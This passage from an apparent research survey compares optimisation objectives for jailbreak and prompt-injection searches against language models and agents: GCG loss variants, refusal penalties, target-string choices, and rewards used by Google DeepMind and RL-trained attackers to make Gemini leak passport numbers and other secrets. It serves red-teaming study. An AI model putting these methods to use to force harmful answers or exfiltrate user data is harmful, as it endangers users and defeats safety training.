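*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) allowed 300 steps and used a stricter judge that also rated relevance and usefulness. Selected openings had an average success rate of 29.0% across four models, against 25.5% for GCG, but did worse than GCG on Llama-3, at 25% against 42%. The two teams share several members, and each was promoting a rival method, so independent tests would be more convincing. Their results suggest that the advantage of a selected opening depends on how long the search runs and when it stops.

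Xiu and colleagues object that an opening chosen in advance stays fixed while the adversarial text changes. In each round, their method samples at least 30 answers from the model, picks the one that best combines harm, relevance and other qualities, and uses its first 20 tokens as the next target. *UDora* revises its targets in a similar way for agents. Xiu and colleagues' method eventually succeeded on every request against 40 open models. GPT-OSS-20B was the hardest, with an average of 65 rounds per request, compared with 13.7 across all models. But the method also lengthens the suffix and adjusts the search settings when progress stalls, so the comparison with GCG does not show how much changing the target contributes.

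### Asking for the target in the prompt

Another approach is to make the target natural by requesting it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, point out that GCG tries to produce an opening that nothing in the prompt asks for. They describe the resulting difficulty as a response-pattern constraint:

L_pattern(x) = L(target, x) − L(actual answer, x)

where L is the loss on a string and the actual answer is what the model writes once the jailbreak works. If the model would comply in different words, the search is working to remove a loss that has nothing to do with safety. In their tests on Llama-3-8B, GCG's loss remained well above the range of 0.04 to 0.24 that the model normally gives the first ten tokens of its own answers to harmless requests.

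They describe a similar problem, the "token tail constraint", at the end of the target. When told to begin with a numbered step, Llama-3 inserted a blank line and put the heading in bold, whereas Llama-2 used a single line break and plain text. A loss over the whole target penalises such differences even after the model has complied.

The "guiding" loss addresses both constraints. The prompt tells the model to start its answer with the target, and the loss covers only the target's first tokens, just two in the main version. The searched text also goes before the request instead of after it. Yang and colleagues optimised one text on 20 requests and tested it on 200, both on the model used for the search and on seven others:

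| Version | Llama-3-8B, used for the search | Average on seven other models | Llama-2-7B, used for the search | Average on seven other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG with an opening suited to the model | 31.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% | 20.5% |
| Shorter loss only | 25.8% | 14.1% | 20.7% | 18.6% |
| Instruction in the prompt only | 51.0% | 44.8% | 81.7% | 49.3% |
| Both | 85.2% | 50.3% | 77.8% | 49.9% |

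The instruction accounts for most of the improvement on other models. Shortening the loss made every average worse when the prompt did not ask for the rest of the opening, which supports Zou and colleagues' objection to targeting only the first token. With the instruction, the shorter loss helped greatly on Llama-3 but not at all on Llama-2. The size of the Llama-3 gain is uncertain because the 51.0% figure averages three runs with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the success rate with the loss covering the full target is 71.8% in another comparison in the same paper.

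The instruction also changes the attack. A prompt that asks for a compliant opening may work better whichever score the search uses, so these results do not isolate the benefit of the new loss. The results are also in doubt because Yang and colleagues judged answers with the classifier from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Zhu and colleagues had found that this classifier often counted incomplete or unfaithful answers as successes, and an instruction to repeat the opening could produce more such answers.

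The text found on Llama-3 succeeded on only 13.5% of requests to GPT-4 and 10.7% of requests to Gemma-7B. All the models are now old, but researchers studying universal suffixes have been slow to switch to newer ones. *Breadth Beats Depth* still used two of the same models for its searches in September 2026.

These repairs were all designed for jailbreaks, but a tester could adapt the idea to tool calls. The tester could openly ask the agent, as a user, to send a harmless email and see which quotes, spacing and argument order it normally uses. Writing the target in that format would keep the agent's usual formatting from lowering the score, but the score would still miss any other form of the call that the adversarial text made more likely.

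## Attempts to combine token scores differently

In the 20-token example, the opening token had a probability of 0.0001 after text A and the other 19 tokens had 0.99 each, while all 20 tokens had 0.6 after text B. Text A scored higher because the sum and the mean count every target token equally. Several research teams have kept the fixed target string and changed only how they combine the token scores.

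The loss on the target token at position t, written ℓₜ, is its negative log-probability under teacher forcing. The table shows the main rules applied to both texts. A lower loss is better.

| Rule | Loss | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Σ ℓₜ | 9.40 | 10.22 |
| Mean | (1/n) Σ ℓₜ | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Worst token | max ℓₜ | 9.21 | 0.51 |
| Mellowmax with ω = 1 | (1/ω) log((1/n) Σ exp(ωℓₜ)) | 6.22 | 0.51 |
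| Mean, with no reward above 60% | (1/n) Σ max(ℓₜ, −log 0.6) | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Weights of 1/t | Σ ℓₜ/t | 9.24 | 1.84 |
| Cosine weights wₜ | Σ wₜℓₜ | 9.35 | 8.23 |
| Opening token only | ℓ₁ | 9.21 | 0.51 |

A search would keep text A under the sum or the mean, and text B under any of the other rules. But a rule that gets one invented example right is easy to design, and results from real searches are mixed.

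### The worst token and softer versions of it

Greedy decoding departs from the target as soon as one target token is less likely than a rival. This suggests scoring a string by its least likely token alone:

L_max(x) = max ℓₜ, over all positions t

If this loss is below 0.69, every target token has a probability above one half, so greedy decoding must produce the whole string. Text B meets this condition easily, although its summed loss is far too high to give the same guarantee.

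The rule counts only the worst token, so an edit to text A could cut the probability of each later token from 0.99 to 0.01 without changing the loss. The worst token may also be one that doesn't matter. Suppose an agent almost always makes the malicious tool call, but puts its arguments in single quotes 95% of the time, and the target string has double quotes. The worst-token loss can't fall below 3.0 unless the agent starts using double quotes more often, however well the attack works. The same quotation mark adds only 0.15 to a mean over 20 tokens.

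In its actor-critic search, Google DeepMind tried maximising the lowest token log-probability in the malicious call. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that this did not make the search more efficient in practice, and neither did summing the log-probabilities or dropping the refusal term. These were initial experiments, and the paper gives no figures for them.

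Mellowmax is a compromise between the mean and the worst token. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, describe using it in a contest where they had to find inputs that made a model output particular strings exactly. They reasoned that under greedy decoding, the positions where the model can leave the target matter more than the rest. They started from the worst-token loss and replaced the maximum with a smooth version:

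mm_ω(x) = (1/ω) × log((1/n) × Σ exp(ω × ℓₜ))

Mellowmax is close to the mean loss when ω is near zero and close to the loss on the worst token when ω is large. The mean loss is minus the logarithm of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and mellowmax with ω = 1 is minus the logarithm of their harmonic mean. A single tiny probability lowers the harmonic mean much more than the geometric mean. For text A the geometric mean is 0.62 and the harmonic mean is 0.002. For text B both are 0.6.

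The formula can also be seen as a weighted average whose weights change during the search. For small changes in the losses, each token's weight is proportional to exp(ωℓₜ). In text A with ω = 1, the opening token has 99.8% of the weight, compared with 5% in the ordinary mean. Its share falls as the opening becomes more likely. In this example, any ω above about 0.02 ranks B first.

Straznickas and his teammates later compared the two losses on 80 target strings, with four starting points each and a limit of 50 steps. GCG forced the target in fewer than one eighth of the runs with the ordinary loss and in more than one fifth with mellowmax. They cautioned that the contest organisers had trained the models to resist GCG with its ordinary loss, so any unfamiliar loss might have done better. The task may also have been just hard enough for an improvement to look large. They remembered gains on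 ordinary jailbreaks of Llama-2 as well, but gave no numbers. They also report that tuning GCG's other settings cut the average time to force a string from 120 seconds to 17.

Two members of that team, Thompson and Sklar, later used a simpler correction in *FLRT*. Once a target token's probability passes 0.6, raising it further no longer improves their loss. This removes text A's advantage, which came from raising 19 tokens from 0.6 to 0.99. The cutoff does little harm under greedy decoding, because a token with a probability of 0.6 is already the most likely one.

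### Weights that fall with position

If the opening largely determines how an answer continues, a tester can simply give early tokens more weight:

L_w(x) = Σ wₜ × ℓₜ

With wₜ = 1/t, the first token counts twenty times as much as the twentieth. Unlike using mellowmax, using fixed weights means deciding in advance which tokens will be hardest to elicit. Emphasizing early tokens suits a jailbreak whose main obstacle is a refusal at the start, but it suits a tool call less well because later tokens, such as the attacker's address, matter just as much.

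*Don't Say No*, the paper by Zhou and colleagues, uses gentler weights in an attack called DSN:

wₜ = 0.5 + 0.5 × cos((t/n) × π/2)

These weights fall from almost 1 at the opening to 0.5 at the last token, so the opening counts only about twice as much as the end. This puts text B slightly ahead of text A.

However, the formula printed in the paper does not have this effect. It multiplies each token's probability by its weight and then takes the logarithm of the product. The logarithm turns the weights into a separate sum:

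−log Π (wₜ × pₜ) = Σ ℓₜ − Σ log wₜ

Here pₜ is the probability of the target token at position t. The second sum depends only on the length of the target, so it is the same for every candidate. With 20 tokens it adds 4.75, which makes the losses 14.16 for text A and 14.97 for text B, so A still has the lower loss. The gradient doesn't change either, so GCG would shortlist and keep the same suffixes as before. The same is true if the loss is summed over several requests or includes a penalty on refusals. The weights emphasise the early tokens only if they multiply the log terms, as in L_w.

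The experiments may well have used the working version. Zhou and colleagues varied α, the strength of DSN's refusal penalty, on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-13B, including α = 0, which leaves only the cosine weights. They report that DSN beat GCG at every setting. Under the printed formula, DSN with α = 0 would be plain GCG, so the gain at that setting suggests that the program weights the log terms, though chance differences between runs could also explain it. The code is public, so anyone who reuses the method can check which version it computes.

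Liao and Sun reweighted the first few tokens, but many failures remained. They don't report the weights or success rates, so reweighting could still have raised the success rate.

### The opening token first, or alone

A search can also optimise for the opening of the target before the rest. *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) does this in two stages with a method called DeGCG. The first stage minimises only ℓ₁, summed over many requests, with an opening such as "Sure" that fits them all. The second stage starts from the resulting suffix and minimises the loss on the whole target. The paper argues that GCG's usual loss makes the search less efficient by mixing the signal from the opening with signals from easier tokens. When both stages attack the same model, the search alternates between them, switching when the current stage's loss is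 low enough or its steps run out.

DeGCG had 500 steps in total, the same as the GCG baseline. The table gives success rates on held-out requests for four models of about 7 billion parameters, when both stages attacked the same model:

| Model | GCG | DeGCG |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.5% | 39.0% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 69.4% | 81.1% |
| Starling-LM | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Mistral | 84.4% | 84.3% |

The first stage also helped on Llama-2 when it ran on a different model. Suffixes that began on one of the other three models and finished on Llama-2 succeeded on 25.2% to 29.6% of requests, still above GCG's 19.5%. For Mistral, the same procedure succeeded on 78.6% to 86.8% of requests, which is no clear improvement.

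Some of this gain could come from the better starting point rather than the separate loss. When Straznickas and colleagues began a search from an input known to trigger one planted string, they often found an input for an unrelated string much faster, in some cases within one to three steps.

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) describes a random search that scores only the first token of the target. The search changes a few neighbouring tokens of a 25-token suffix and keeps the change if "Sure" becomes more likely as the first token of the answer. It needs only one log-probability per query and no gradients, so it also works on some models that are available only through an online service.

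Zou and colleagues had rejected a one-token target because a suffix could make "Sure" likely by changing the subject. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion reduce that risk with a long handwritten prompt that tells the model how to begin and structure its answer. On Llama-2-7B, this prompt alone succeeded on none of 50 requests. Adding the random search raised the success rate to 50%, and starting the search for a hard request from a suffix that had worked on an easier one raised it to 100%. An answer counted as a success only if GPT-4 gave it the highest rating.

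These results show that the opening token's probability can guide a search very well when something else makes the rest of the answer come out right. Andriushchenko and colleagues also used this probability to choose the rules in their handwritten prompt one at a time. For a tool call, though, it would be a poor final measure on its own, because the rest of the call has to be right too.

### Margins over rival tokens

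Greedy decoding also depends on rival tokens, so a margin loss compares each target token with its strongest rival. One way to write it is

ℓ_margin,t = max(0, κ + log p(best rival) − log pₜ)

where κ is the lead the target token must have before its loss reaches zero. With κ = 0, the loss is zero whenever the target token is at least as likely as every rival, which is what greedy decoding requires, apart from ties. The method comes from attacks on image classifiers, and Sitawarin and colleagues brought it to jailbreaks in *PAL*.

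The size of the margin, κ, can change which text a search keeps. Suppose that at each position in texts A and B, a single rival has all the probability that the target token doesn't. With κ = 0, the summed margin loss is 9.21 for A and zero for B, which correctly favours B. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) used a margin of 5 in *TROPT*, a toolkit for building and comparing searches of this kind. With that margin, a target token has to be about 148 times as likely as its best rival before its loss falls to zero. The summed losses become 21.9 for A and 91.9 for B, because B is now penalized on 20 tokens that are already more likely than their rivals. Ben-Tov and Sharif also multiplied the opening token's penalty by five, which gives 78.7 for A and 110.3 for B, so a search would still keep A. If many weak rivals shared the remaining probability, the order could reverse.

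### Penalties on refusals

DSN's second change is to penalise refusals. Zhou and colleagues argue that refusals are easier to target than harmful answers because they vary less in wording. For a refusal token with probability q, the penalty is

−log(1 − q)

DSN penalizes each refusal token by −log(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. It sums this penalty over a short list of refusal phrases and the positions where they could appear, multiplies the total by α and adds it to the loss on the affirmative opening. Suppose the first token of a refusal has a probability of 0.9 under text A and 0.4 under text B. With α = 1 and a penalty on that token only, the summed loss rises from 9.40 to 11.70 for A and from 10.22 to 10.73 for B, so B now has the lower loss.

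This penalty works better than the subtraction in the malicious-minus-refusal score because a search gains almost nothing from making rare refusals even rarer. Reducing a refusal's probability from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million improves the subtracted log-probability by 9.2, although the model almost never refuses in either case. The same change improves DSN's penalty by only 0.0001.

Zhou and colleagues searched for suffixes on 25 requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and tested them on AdvBench and two other sets. Averaged over five models, the success rate rose from 54.6% with GCG to 67.0% with DSN on AdvBench, from 52.4% to 68.4% on JailbreakBench, and from 55.2% to 73.8% on MaliciousInstruct. The smallest gain (3 points) and the largest (35 points) were both on Llama-3-8B, but with different test sets. The extra terms increased the running time by less than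 1%.

These figures combine the cosine weights with the refusal penalty, so they do not show how much each contributes. They also rely on the HarmBench classifier, which Zhu and colleagues found accepts too many incomplete answers. The refusal penalty could produce more incomplete answers, because a model can avoid every listed refusal phrase and still not give the information.

The refusal penalty is less useful in prompt injection, where making refusals rarer may only lead the model to write more of the summaries that the user asked for. This may be why Google DeepMind saw no practical difference when it removed the refusal term from its score.

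### A common test of several losses

In the most recent controlled comparison, Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model, and changed one part of the attack at a time. They searched with MAC, a version of GCG that also uses gradients from earlier steps. They ran each variant on 15 harmful requests with three random starts each, which produced 45 suffixes, and limited each run to about as much computation as one original GCG run. They then attached every suffix to 100 other harmful requests, had a judge model rate the answers, and used the average rating as the suffix's score.

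None of the changes to the loss brought a consistent gain. The margin loss had a slightly lower median score than the ordinary loss, and the loss that stops rewarding tokens above 60% also did worse. A penalty on the model's internal signs of refusal, which differs from DSN's list of phrases, did slightly better. A loss that Ben-Tov and Sharif had developed with Geva, which rewards attention to the suffix, scored slightly below the ordinary loss, so there is no sign that they favoured their own work.

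In a second version of the test, each search optimised one suffix on ten requests at once, with seven random starts. The 60% limit raised the median to about 1.5 times that of the ordinary loss, possibly because it stops a search from lowering its average on requests it has already solved. That problem arises only when there are several requests. But there were only seven runs, and the loss with the limit had done worse with single requests.

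Changing the target helped more than changing the loss. Ben-Tov and Sharif took a copy of the model with its refusals disabled and used the start of its answer as the target string. This raised the median to more than 1.5 times the baseline with single requests and to about 2.9 times with ten. Starting the search from a handwritten jailbreak instead of random tokens more than doubled the single-request median, though the results varied more between runs.

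They also tried the handwritten prompt from Andriushchenko and colleagues. On Gemma-3, it scored 72% with a row of exclamation marks in place of an optimised suffix, compared with 2% for the exclamation marks alone. Optimising the suffix raised the average with single requests by at most about 6 points, so the prompt accounted for nearly all of the score. On Llama-2-7B, the prompt achieved nothing without the search.

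The comparison covers one model and doesn't include the worst-token loss, mellowmax, the opening token alone or weights that fall steadily with position. Because it scores each suffix on new requests, it could also miss a loss that helps only with the request used in the search.

### Why the results disagree

| Change to the loss | Test | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Worst token, sum, or malicious call alone | Tool calls by Gemini | No practical gain |
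| More weight on the first few tokens | GCG on Llama-2-7B | Many low-loss suffixes still failed |
| Mellowmax | Exact strings, models trained to resist GCG | From under 1/8 to over 1/5 of runs |
| Opening token first (DeGCG) | Jailbreaks of four models | Doubled on Llama-2, unchanged on Mistral |
| Cosine weights and refusal penalty (DSN) | Jailbreaks of five models | Average gains of 12 to 19 points |
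| Margin of 5, opening penalty times five | Gemma-3-12B | Slightly below the ordinary loss |
| No reward above 60% | Gemma-3-12B | Worse with one request, about 1.5 times better with ten |

The results probably differ partly because the opening is a bigger obstacle for some models than for others. DeGCG helped most on Llama-2, which usually refuses from the first word, and had no effect on Mistral, where GCG already succeeded 84% of the time. If Gemma-3 rarely refuses outright, as Zhu and colleagues found with Gemma-2-9B, extra weight on the opening should help little, and a better target string should help more, as it did in the common test. But DSN raised the success rate on Gemma-2-9B from 56% to 71% on AdvBench, so the choice of model can't fully explain the results.

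The length of the search also matters. A search with the ordinary loss has to improve text A's opening eventually, so a rule that makes the search work on the opening sooner should help most in a short search. The mellowmax comparison stopped after 50 steps, a tenth of a standard GCG run. When Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked 14 search methods by the loss each reached, the ranking at one thirtieth of the full budget correlated only moderately (0.58) with the final ranking. A comparison of loss functions could depend on the stopping point in the same way.

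Searches also use the score differently. GCG picks the best of several hundred suffixes that differ by one token, so their scores are often close and a small change in the token weights can decide which one it keeps. In Google DeepMind's actor-critic search, a model rewrites the planted text in ordinary language. A rewrite may make the whole tool call more or less likely, in which case most ways of combining the token scores would give a similar ranking. A better loss also can't make up for a weak search. When Zhou and colleagues put the DSN loss into AutoDAN, a method that writes more readable suffixes, it failed against Llama models, as AutoDAN's original loss had.

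Some of the differences may be noise. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran two implementations of GCG with identical settings on Gemma-3-12B. The average final losses were 0.60 and 0.63 over 45 runs each, but the spread within each set was more than 0.3, so a modest improvement would be hard to detect in a few runs. Small technical details can matter as much. Zhou and colleagues found that nearly 60% of their successful suffixes for Llama-2 became much less effective after slight changes to the chat format, including one extra space. The teams that proposed the methods also reported the clearest gains.

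The ordinary loss is a better guide to large differences than to small ones. Across Ben-Tov and Sharif's 14 search methods and four models, methods that reached lower losses also tended to produce more harmful answers, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A new weighting could still improve the choice between similar candidates, but this correlation makes a large gain from weighting alone less likely.

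Combining token scores differently may help less with tool calls. In a separate test on Gemini 2.0, Google DeepMind made random changes to the spelling and capitalisation of a planted instruction and kept whichever version succeeded most often. Over 100 steps, the success rate rose from 8% to 44% on the 1,000 conversations used for the search, and from 4% to 32% on 500 others. For the best version at each step, the team also recorded a probability that Gemini would send the user's passport number. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports little correlation between this probability and the success rate. The true probability of a successful call would have risen with the success rate, so the recorded number must have been a rough estimate, perhaps based on one wording of the call. If so, weighting the tokens differently would still have left out every other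 wording.

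## Attempts to score what the model actually does

Instead of scoring a target string, a search can run the model, check what it did and count the successes. The count includes every wording that works and reflects the decoding settings in use, so it measures the success rate directly, but it can take many trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an edit has doubled the success rate, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester needs about 40 trials each of the original and edited texts if the rate rose from 30% to 60%. If it rose from 0.1% to 0.2%, each text needs about 23,000.

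Rare success is an even bigger obstacle for reinforcement learning, which several recent injection tests use to train an attacker model. For each task, the attacker writes a group of K texts. The tester runs the target model on each one and gives the text a reward of 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. The usual training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then makes texts that scored above their group's average more likely and the others less likely. If every text in the group earns the same reward, there is nothing to compare and the attacker learns nothing. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance that a group contains both successes and failures, when each text succeeds with probability s:

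1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

With s at 0.001 and groups of 8, the attacker learns something from only 0.8% of groups. Larger groups hardly help, because groups of 64 raise the figure to 6.2% but each needs eight times as many trials. When s reaches 0.05, the attacker learns something from 34% of groups of 8.

### Learning from success alone

Training on success alone can work if the attacker sometimes succeeds. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to attack Meta-SecAlign-8B, which resists most handwritten injections. The attacker was rewarded only when the target carried out the planted instruction. With ordinary GRPO, single attempts succeeded 5% of the time on average across 13 benchmarks. The attacker had stopped trying anything but the few texts that happened to work, and the many failures outweighed the few successes in each update.

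The researchers added a bonus for varied output and gave successes extra weight while they were rare. Together these changes raised the success rate to 87%, compared with 57% for the bonus alone and 9% for the extra weight alone. The reward was the same in all four versions, so the gain came entirely from how the training used it. The paper does not include a comparison with a log-probability score.

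The same method failed on stronger targets. *Climbing the Hill* used it against GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, two recent OpenAI models, on a benchmark of 560 injection cases. The trained attacker never succeeded, even with ten attempts per case. The researchers then kept the same reward but trained the attacker first on the weaker GPT-5-nano, then on Luna, then on Terra. After this training, the attacker succeeded within ten attempts in 93.8% of cases on Luna and 45.0% on Terra.

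The attacker's success depended heavily on the order of its targets. An attacker that trained on GPT-4o-mini before Luna succeeded on Luna in only 1.4% of cases, and one that went straight from GPT-5-nano to Terra succeeded on Terra in 1.6%. The researchers therefore checked before each stage that the attacker already had some success against the next model.

OpenAI has also used reinforcement learning in its own tests. According to *Climbing the Hill*, it trained an internal model called GPT-Red to find prompt injections through self-play, in which models train against each other. OpenAI had not released the training details when the paper appeared in September 2026, so the paper could not compare GPT-Red's reward with the others.

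### Partial credit for failed attempts

The alternative to easier targets is a score that separates promising failures from hopeless ones. Google DeepMind uses one such score, an edit-distance reward, in its version of Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). In TAP, a model rewrites the planted text along several branches, and the search drops the branches that score badly. The edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the agent's output into the desired tool call.

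This score needs no token probabilities, but it still compares the output with one exact string. If the target is again the timer call `set_timer(minutes=10, label="tea")`, the same call with single quotes is two edits away and sets the right timer, while a call for 90 minutes is only one edit away and sets the wrong one. Putting the label before the minutes takes about 20 edits, though the call still sets the same timer. Length also affects the score, because an output 300 characters longer than the target is at least 300 edits away, whatever it contains.

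A judge model could ignore such differences in format, but Google DeepMind found that its judge had trouble ranking failed attacks. Many of the planted texts told the agent to replace the word "PLACEHOLDER" with the secret. The agent often made the right tool call but left the word in. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* says it was unclear whether such a text was worth keeping. Edit distance automatically gives it a good score, which is convenient for the search but does not show that the text is close to working.

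The same paper proposed four other rewards for future work without testing them:

- **Embedding similarity** would convert the agent's output and examples of successful output into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measure how close they are. This should forgive a change of quotes. It might also forgive a wrong character in the attacker's address, which makes the attack fail.
- **A trained classifier** would estimate the probability of success from the prompt and the response. It would need examples of both success and failure, and successes are scarce at the start of a search.
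- **A pattern check** would look for key parts of the intended call, such as the function's name. A tester could give separate credit for the function, the recipient and the secret, and so avoid most of the formatting problem.
- **A success bonus** would add a large reward to an existing score whenever the attack actually worked. It would stop a search from discarding a working text in favour of one that only scores well, but it would do nothing before the first success.

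Other researchers have tested approaches similar to two of these. Geisler and colleagues used a classifier's output as the reward for jailbreaks, and Chen and colleagues combined confirmed success with a comparison between texts.

### The Gemini 2.0 results

Google DeepMind ran TAP, the actor-critic search and the beam search against an undefended version of Gemini 2.0. The table gives the percentage of 500 test conversations in which each search's best text made the agent leak the secret. JSON, a structured data format, can constrain how the attacker writes the planted text.

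| Tool and format | Secret | TAP (edit distance) | Actor-critic (log-probability) | Beam search (log-probability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, JSON | Passport number | 94.8 | 53.4 | 88.0 |
| Email, JSON | Social security number | 72.2 | 12.0 | 46.4 |
| Email, JSON | Password reset token | 12.4 | 64.0 | 86.4 |
| Email, plain text | Passport number | 99.8 | 66.2 | 74.8 |
| Email, plain text | Social security number | 95.2 | 50.6 | 51.4 |
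| Email, plain text | Password reset token | 100.0 | 33.4 | 58.8 |
| Calendar, JSON | Passport number | 97.6 | 99.4 | 91.4 |
| Calendar, JSON | Social security number | 97.2 | 44.6 | 96.0 |
| Calendar, JSON | Password reset token | 99.6 | 29.2 | 10.0 |
| Calendar, plain text | Passport number | 100.0 | 96.8 | 98.6 |
| Calendar, plain text | Social security number | 95.6 | 79.0 | 94.4 |
| Calendar, plain text | Password reset token | 85.6 | 28.4 | 60.6 |

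TAP did better than the actor-critic search in 10 of the 12 settings and better than the beam search in 11. TAP found its best texts after 1,080 to 4,860 queries to Gemini, while the beam search needed between 12,519 and 250,375. The actor-critic search needed fewer queries than TAP to reach its best text in half the settings, but up to 23,760 in the others.

The results don't show whether edit distance explains TAP's lead, because the searches differ in too many other ways. The beam search adds random tokens to a fixed request, while TAP rewrites the whole text and explores several versions at once. The actor-critic search is closer to TAP because a model also rewrites its text, but it has no branching tree. Nobody ran TAP with a log-probability score or the actor-critic search with edit distance, which would have separated the effect of the score from that of the search method.

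A log-probability score can also be good enough. The beam search succeeded more than 90% of the time in four settings, and 86.4% of the time in the one setting where TAP succeeded only 12.4% of the time. The secret in that setting was a password reset token, which averaged 65 characters, compared with 10 or fewer for the other secrets. A call that lacks only the token is therefore about 65 edits from the target, so edit distance may understate how close it is to succeeding. But TAP succeeded on 99.6% and 100% of conversations in two other settings with tokens, so length alone can't explain its low success rate in this one.

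### Rewarding any harmful answer

A cleaner test changes only the search's objective. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) does this for jailbreaks. The success rate is the sum of p(success | y) × p(y | x) over every complete output y. The paper's objective replaces p(success | y) with a judge model's estimate, R(y), which runs from 0 to 1 and serves as the reward for y. The usual GCG loss is the special case in which the objective includes only the target opening, with a reward of 1.

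The search can't list every answer, so it approximates the sum with a handful. REINFORCE, an established reinforcement learning method, turns their rewards into a loss:

L(x) = −Σ (R(yᵢ) − bᵢ) × log p(yᵢ | x), summed over the chosen answers

where bᵢ is the average reward of the other answers. Suppose the judge gives one of four answers a reward of 1 and the others 0. The harmful answer then has a weight of 1, and each of the others has a weight of −1/3. A candidate text scores well by making the harmful answer more likely and the harmless ones less likely. (Geisler and colleagues also add a small constant to bᵢ. If every answer is harmless, the search then moves away from all of them.)

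The method still uses teacher-forced log-probabilities, but the answers it scores change during the search. At each step it uses up to four answers: the usual target opening, the greedy answer, one random sample and, once the model has produced any harmful answers, the most likely of them. It compares GCG's candidates by how probable they make these stored answers, so it doesn't have to generate new answers for every candidate. The greedy and random answers come from the current text, so a refusal that has become rare will usually drop out of the loss, unlike in the malicious-minus-refusal score.

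Geisler and colleagues tested the objective on 200 requests from HarmBench with GCG and with projected gradient descent (PGD), which adjusts a continuous version of the prompt and then converts it back into tokens. The table gives the success rates:

| Model | GCG, target opening | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, target opening | PGD, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
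| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The gap was proportionally largest on a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal activity when it begins to produce harmful content. GCG's success rate rose from 2% of requests with the usual opening to 23% with the new objective. Using harmful answers from the undefended Llama 3 as starting targets raised the rate to 50%, but this figure covers only requests where the attack on the undefended model had worked. With the ordinary loss and an opening chosen by Zhu and colleagues' method, the rate was only 14%.

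Two further experiments show that the improvement comes from including a harmful answer the model has already produced and the model's greedy, or most likely, answer. On Llama 3, GCG succeeded 35% of the time with the target opening alone. The rate barely changed when Geisler and colleagues added a random sample (36%) or extended the opening to a full-length answer (34%). Including the harmful answer raised it to 56%, and adding the greedy answer raised it to 73%.

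The second experiment separated GCG's two uses of the loss: proposing candidates and choosing among them. The new objective worked well for choosing even when GCG proposed candidates using the gradient of the old loss. Choosing among random edits with the new objective also beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin. This is good evidence that the target-opening score ranked candidates badly, and didn't just give poor gradients.

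In one run, the target opening became more likely at first. The greedy answer turned harmful at step 17, and the opening then became less likely. A search using the ordinary loss would have treated that drop as lost progress.

### Sampling more without changing the score

In *Tail-Aware Adversarial Attacks*, another version of their paper on sampling-aware attacks, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) ran existing attacks without changing the search's loss. They saved the adversarial text from every step and afterwards sampled up to 50 answers to each text. They counted an attack as successful if a judge model rated at least one answer as harmful.

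GCG's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B was 32% with one sample and 65% with 50. It rose from 25% to 73% on Gemma-3-1B, and from 6% to 37% on a version of Llama 2 trained to recover from harmful openings. These gains are partly a matter of definition, because an attack counts as successful if it works at least once, so 50 attempts can't do worse than one of them. If an attacker sends one planted text to 50 people, the 50-sample rate is the chance that at least one of their agents obeys, not the share of agents that do.

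Sampling also took much less computation than searching. One GCG step took about 90 times as much computation as one 256-token answer, so 50 samples took little more than half as much as a step. On Llama-3.1-8B, stopping the search early and sampling more matched ordinary GCG's success rate with less than a hundredth of the computation. Sampling during the search to choose among candidates would take much more. One answer for each of GCG's usual 512 candidates would require more than five times as much computation as the step itself, and with only one answer each, nearly all the candidates would still tie at zero early in the search.

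Beyer and colleagues also tried a loss with no target string. It makes the model's first token as unpredictable as possible, in the hope that some of the varied openings lead to harmful answers. After 250 steps on Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate with one sample was 29% for this loss and 37% for the usual target. With 50 samples, this loss did better, at 84% against 79%. Its lead with 50 samples was larger after only five steps, at 64% against 46%. Which loss is better therefore depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. The loss without a target would probably suit tool calls less well, because it spreads probability over many first tokens without specifically favoring the marker that starts a call.

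The log-probability score did fairly well in these experiments. Of the four attacks, only GCG, which uses the score to guide its search, produced texts that consistently became more effective as the search went on. For the other three, much of the apparent progress came from having more chances to sample a harmful answer.

### Comparing each text with the best so far

Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, applied a different kind of partial credit to tool calls. Their method, AutoInject, trains a model with 1.5 billion parameters to write suffixes for a handwritten injection. It uses groups of 8 and at most 260 trials per task. The reward has three parts:

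reward = 0.7 × attack success + 0.3 × user's task completed + γ × comparison

For the comparison, a second model reads the attacker's goal, the user's task, the new suffix and the best suffix so far. It reasons about which suffix is more likely to work, then outputs a one-token verdict. The score is the probability it gives to the new suffix being better. The verdict is a forced choice between two labels, so their probabilities add up to one, unlike those of a tool call and a refusal. The weight γ starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.1 by the halfway point.

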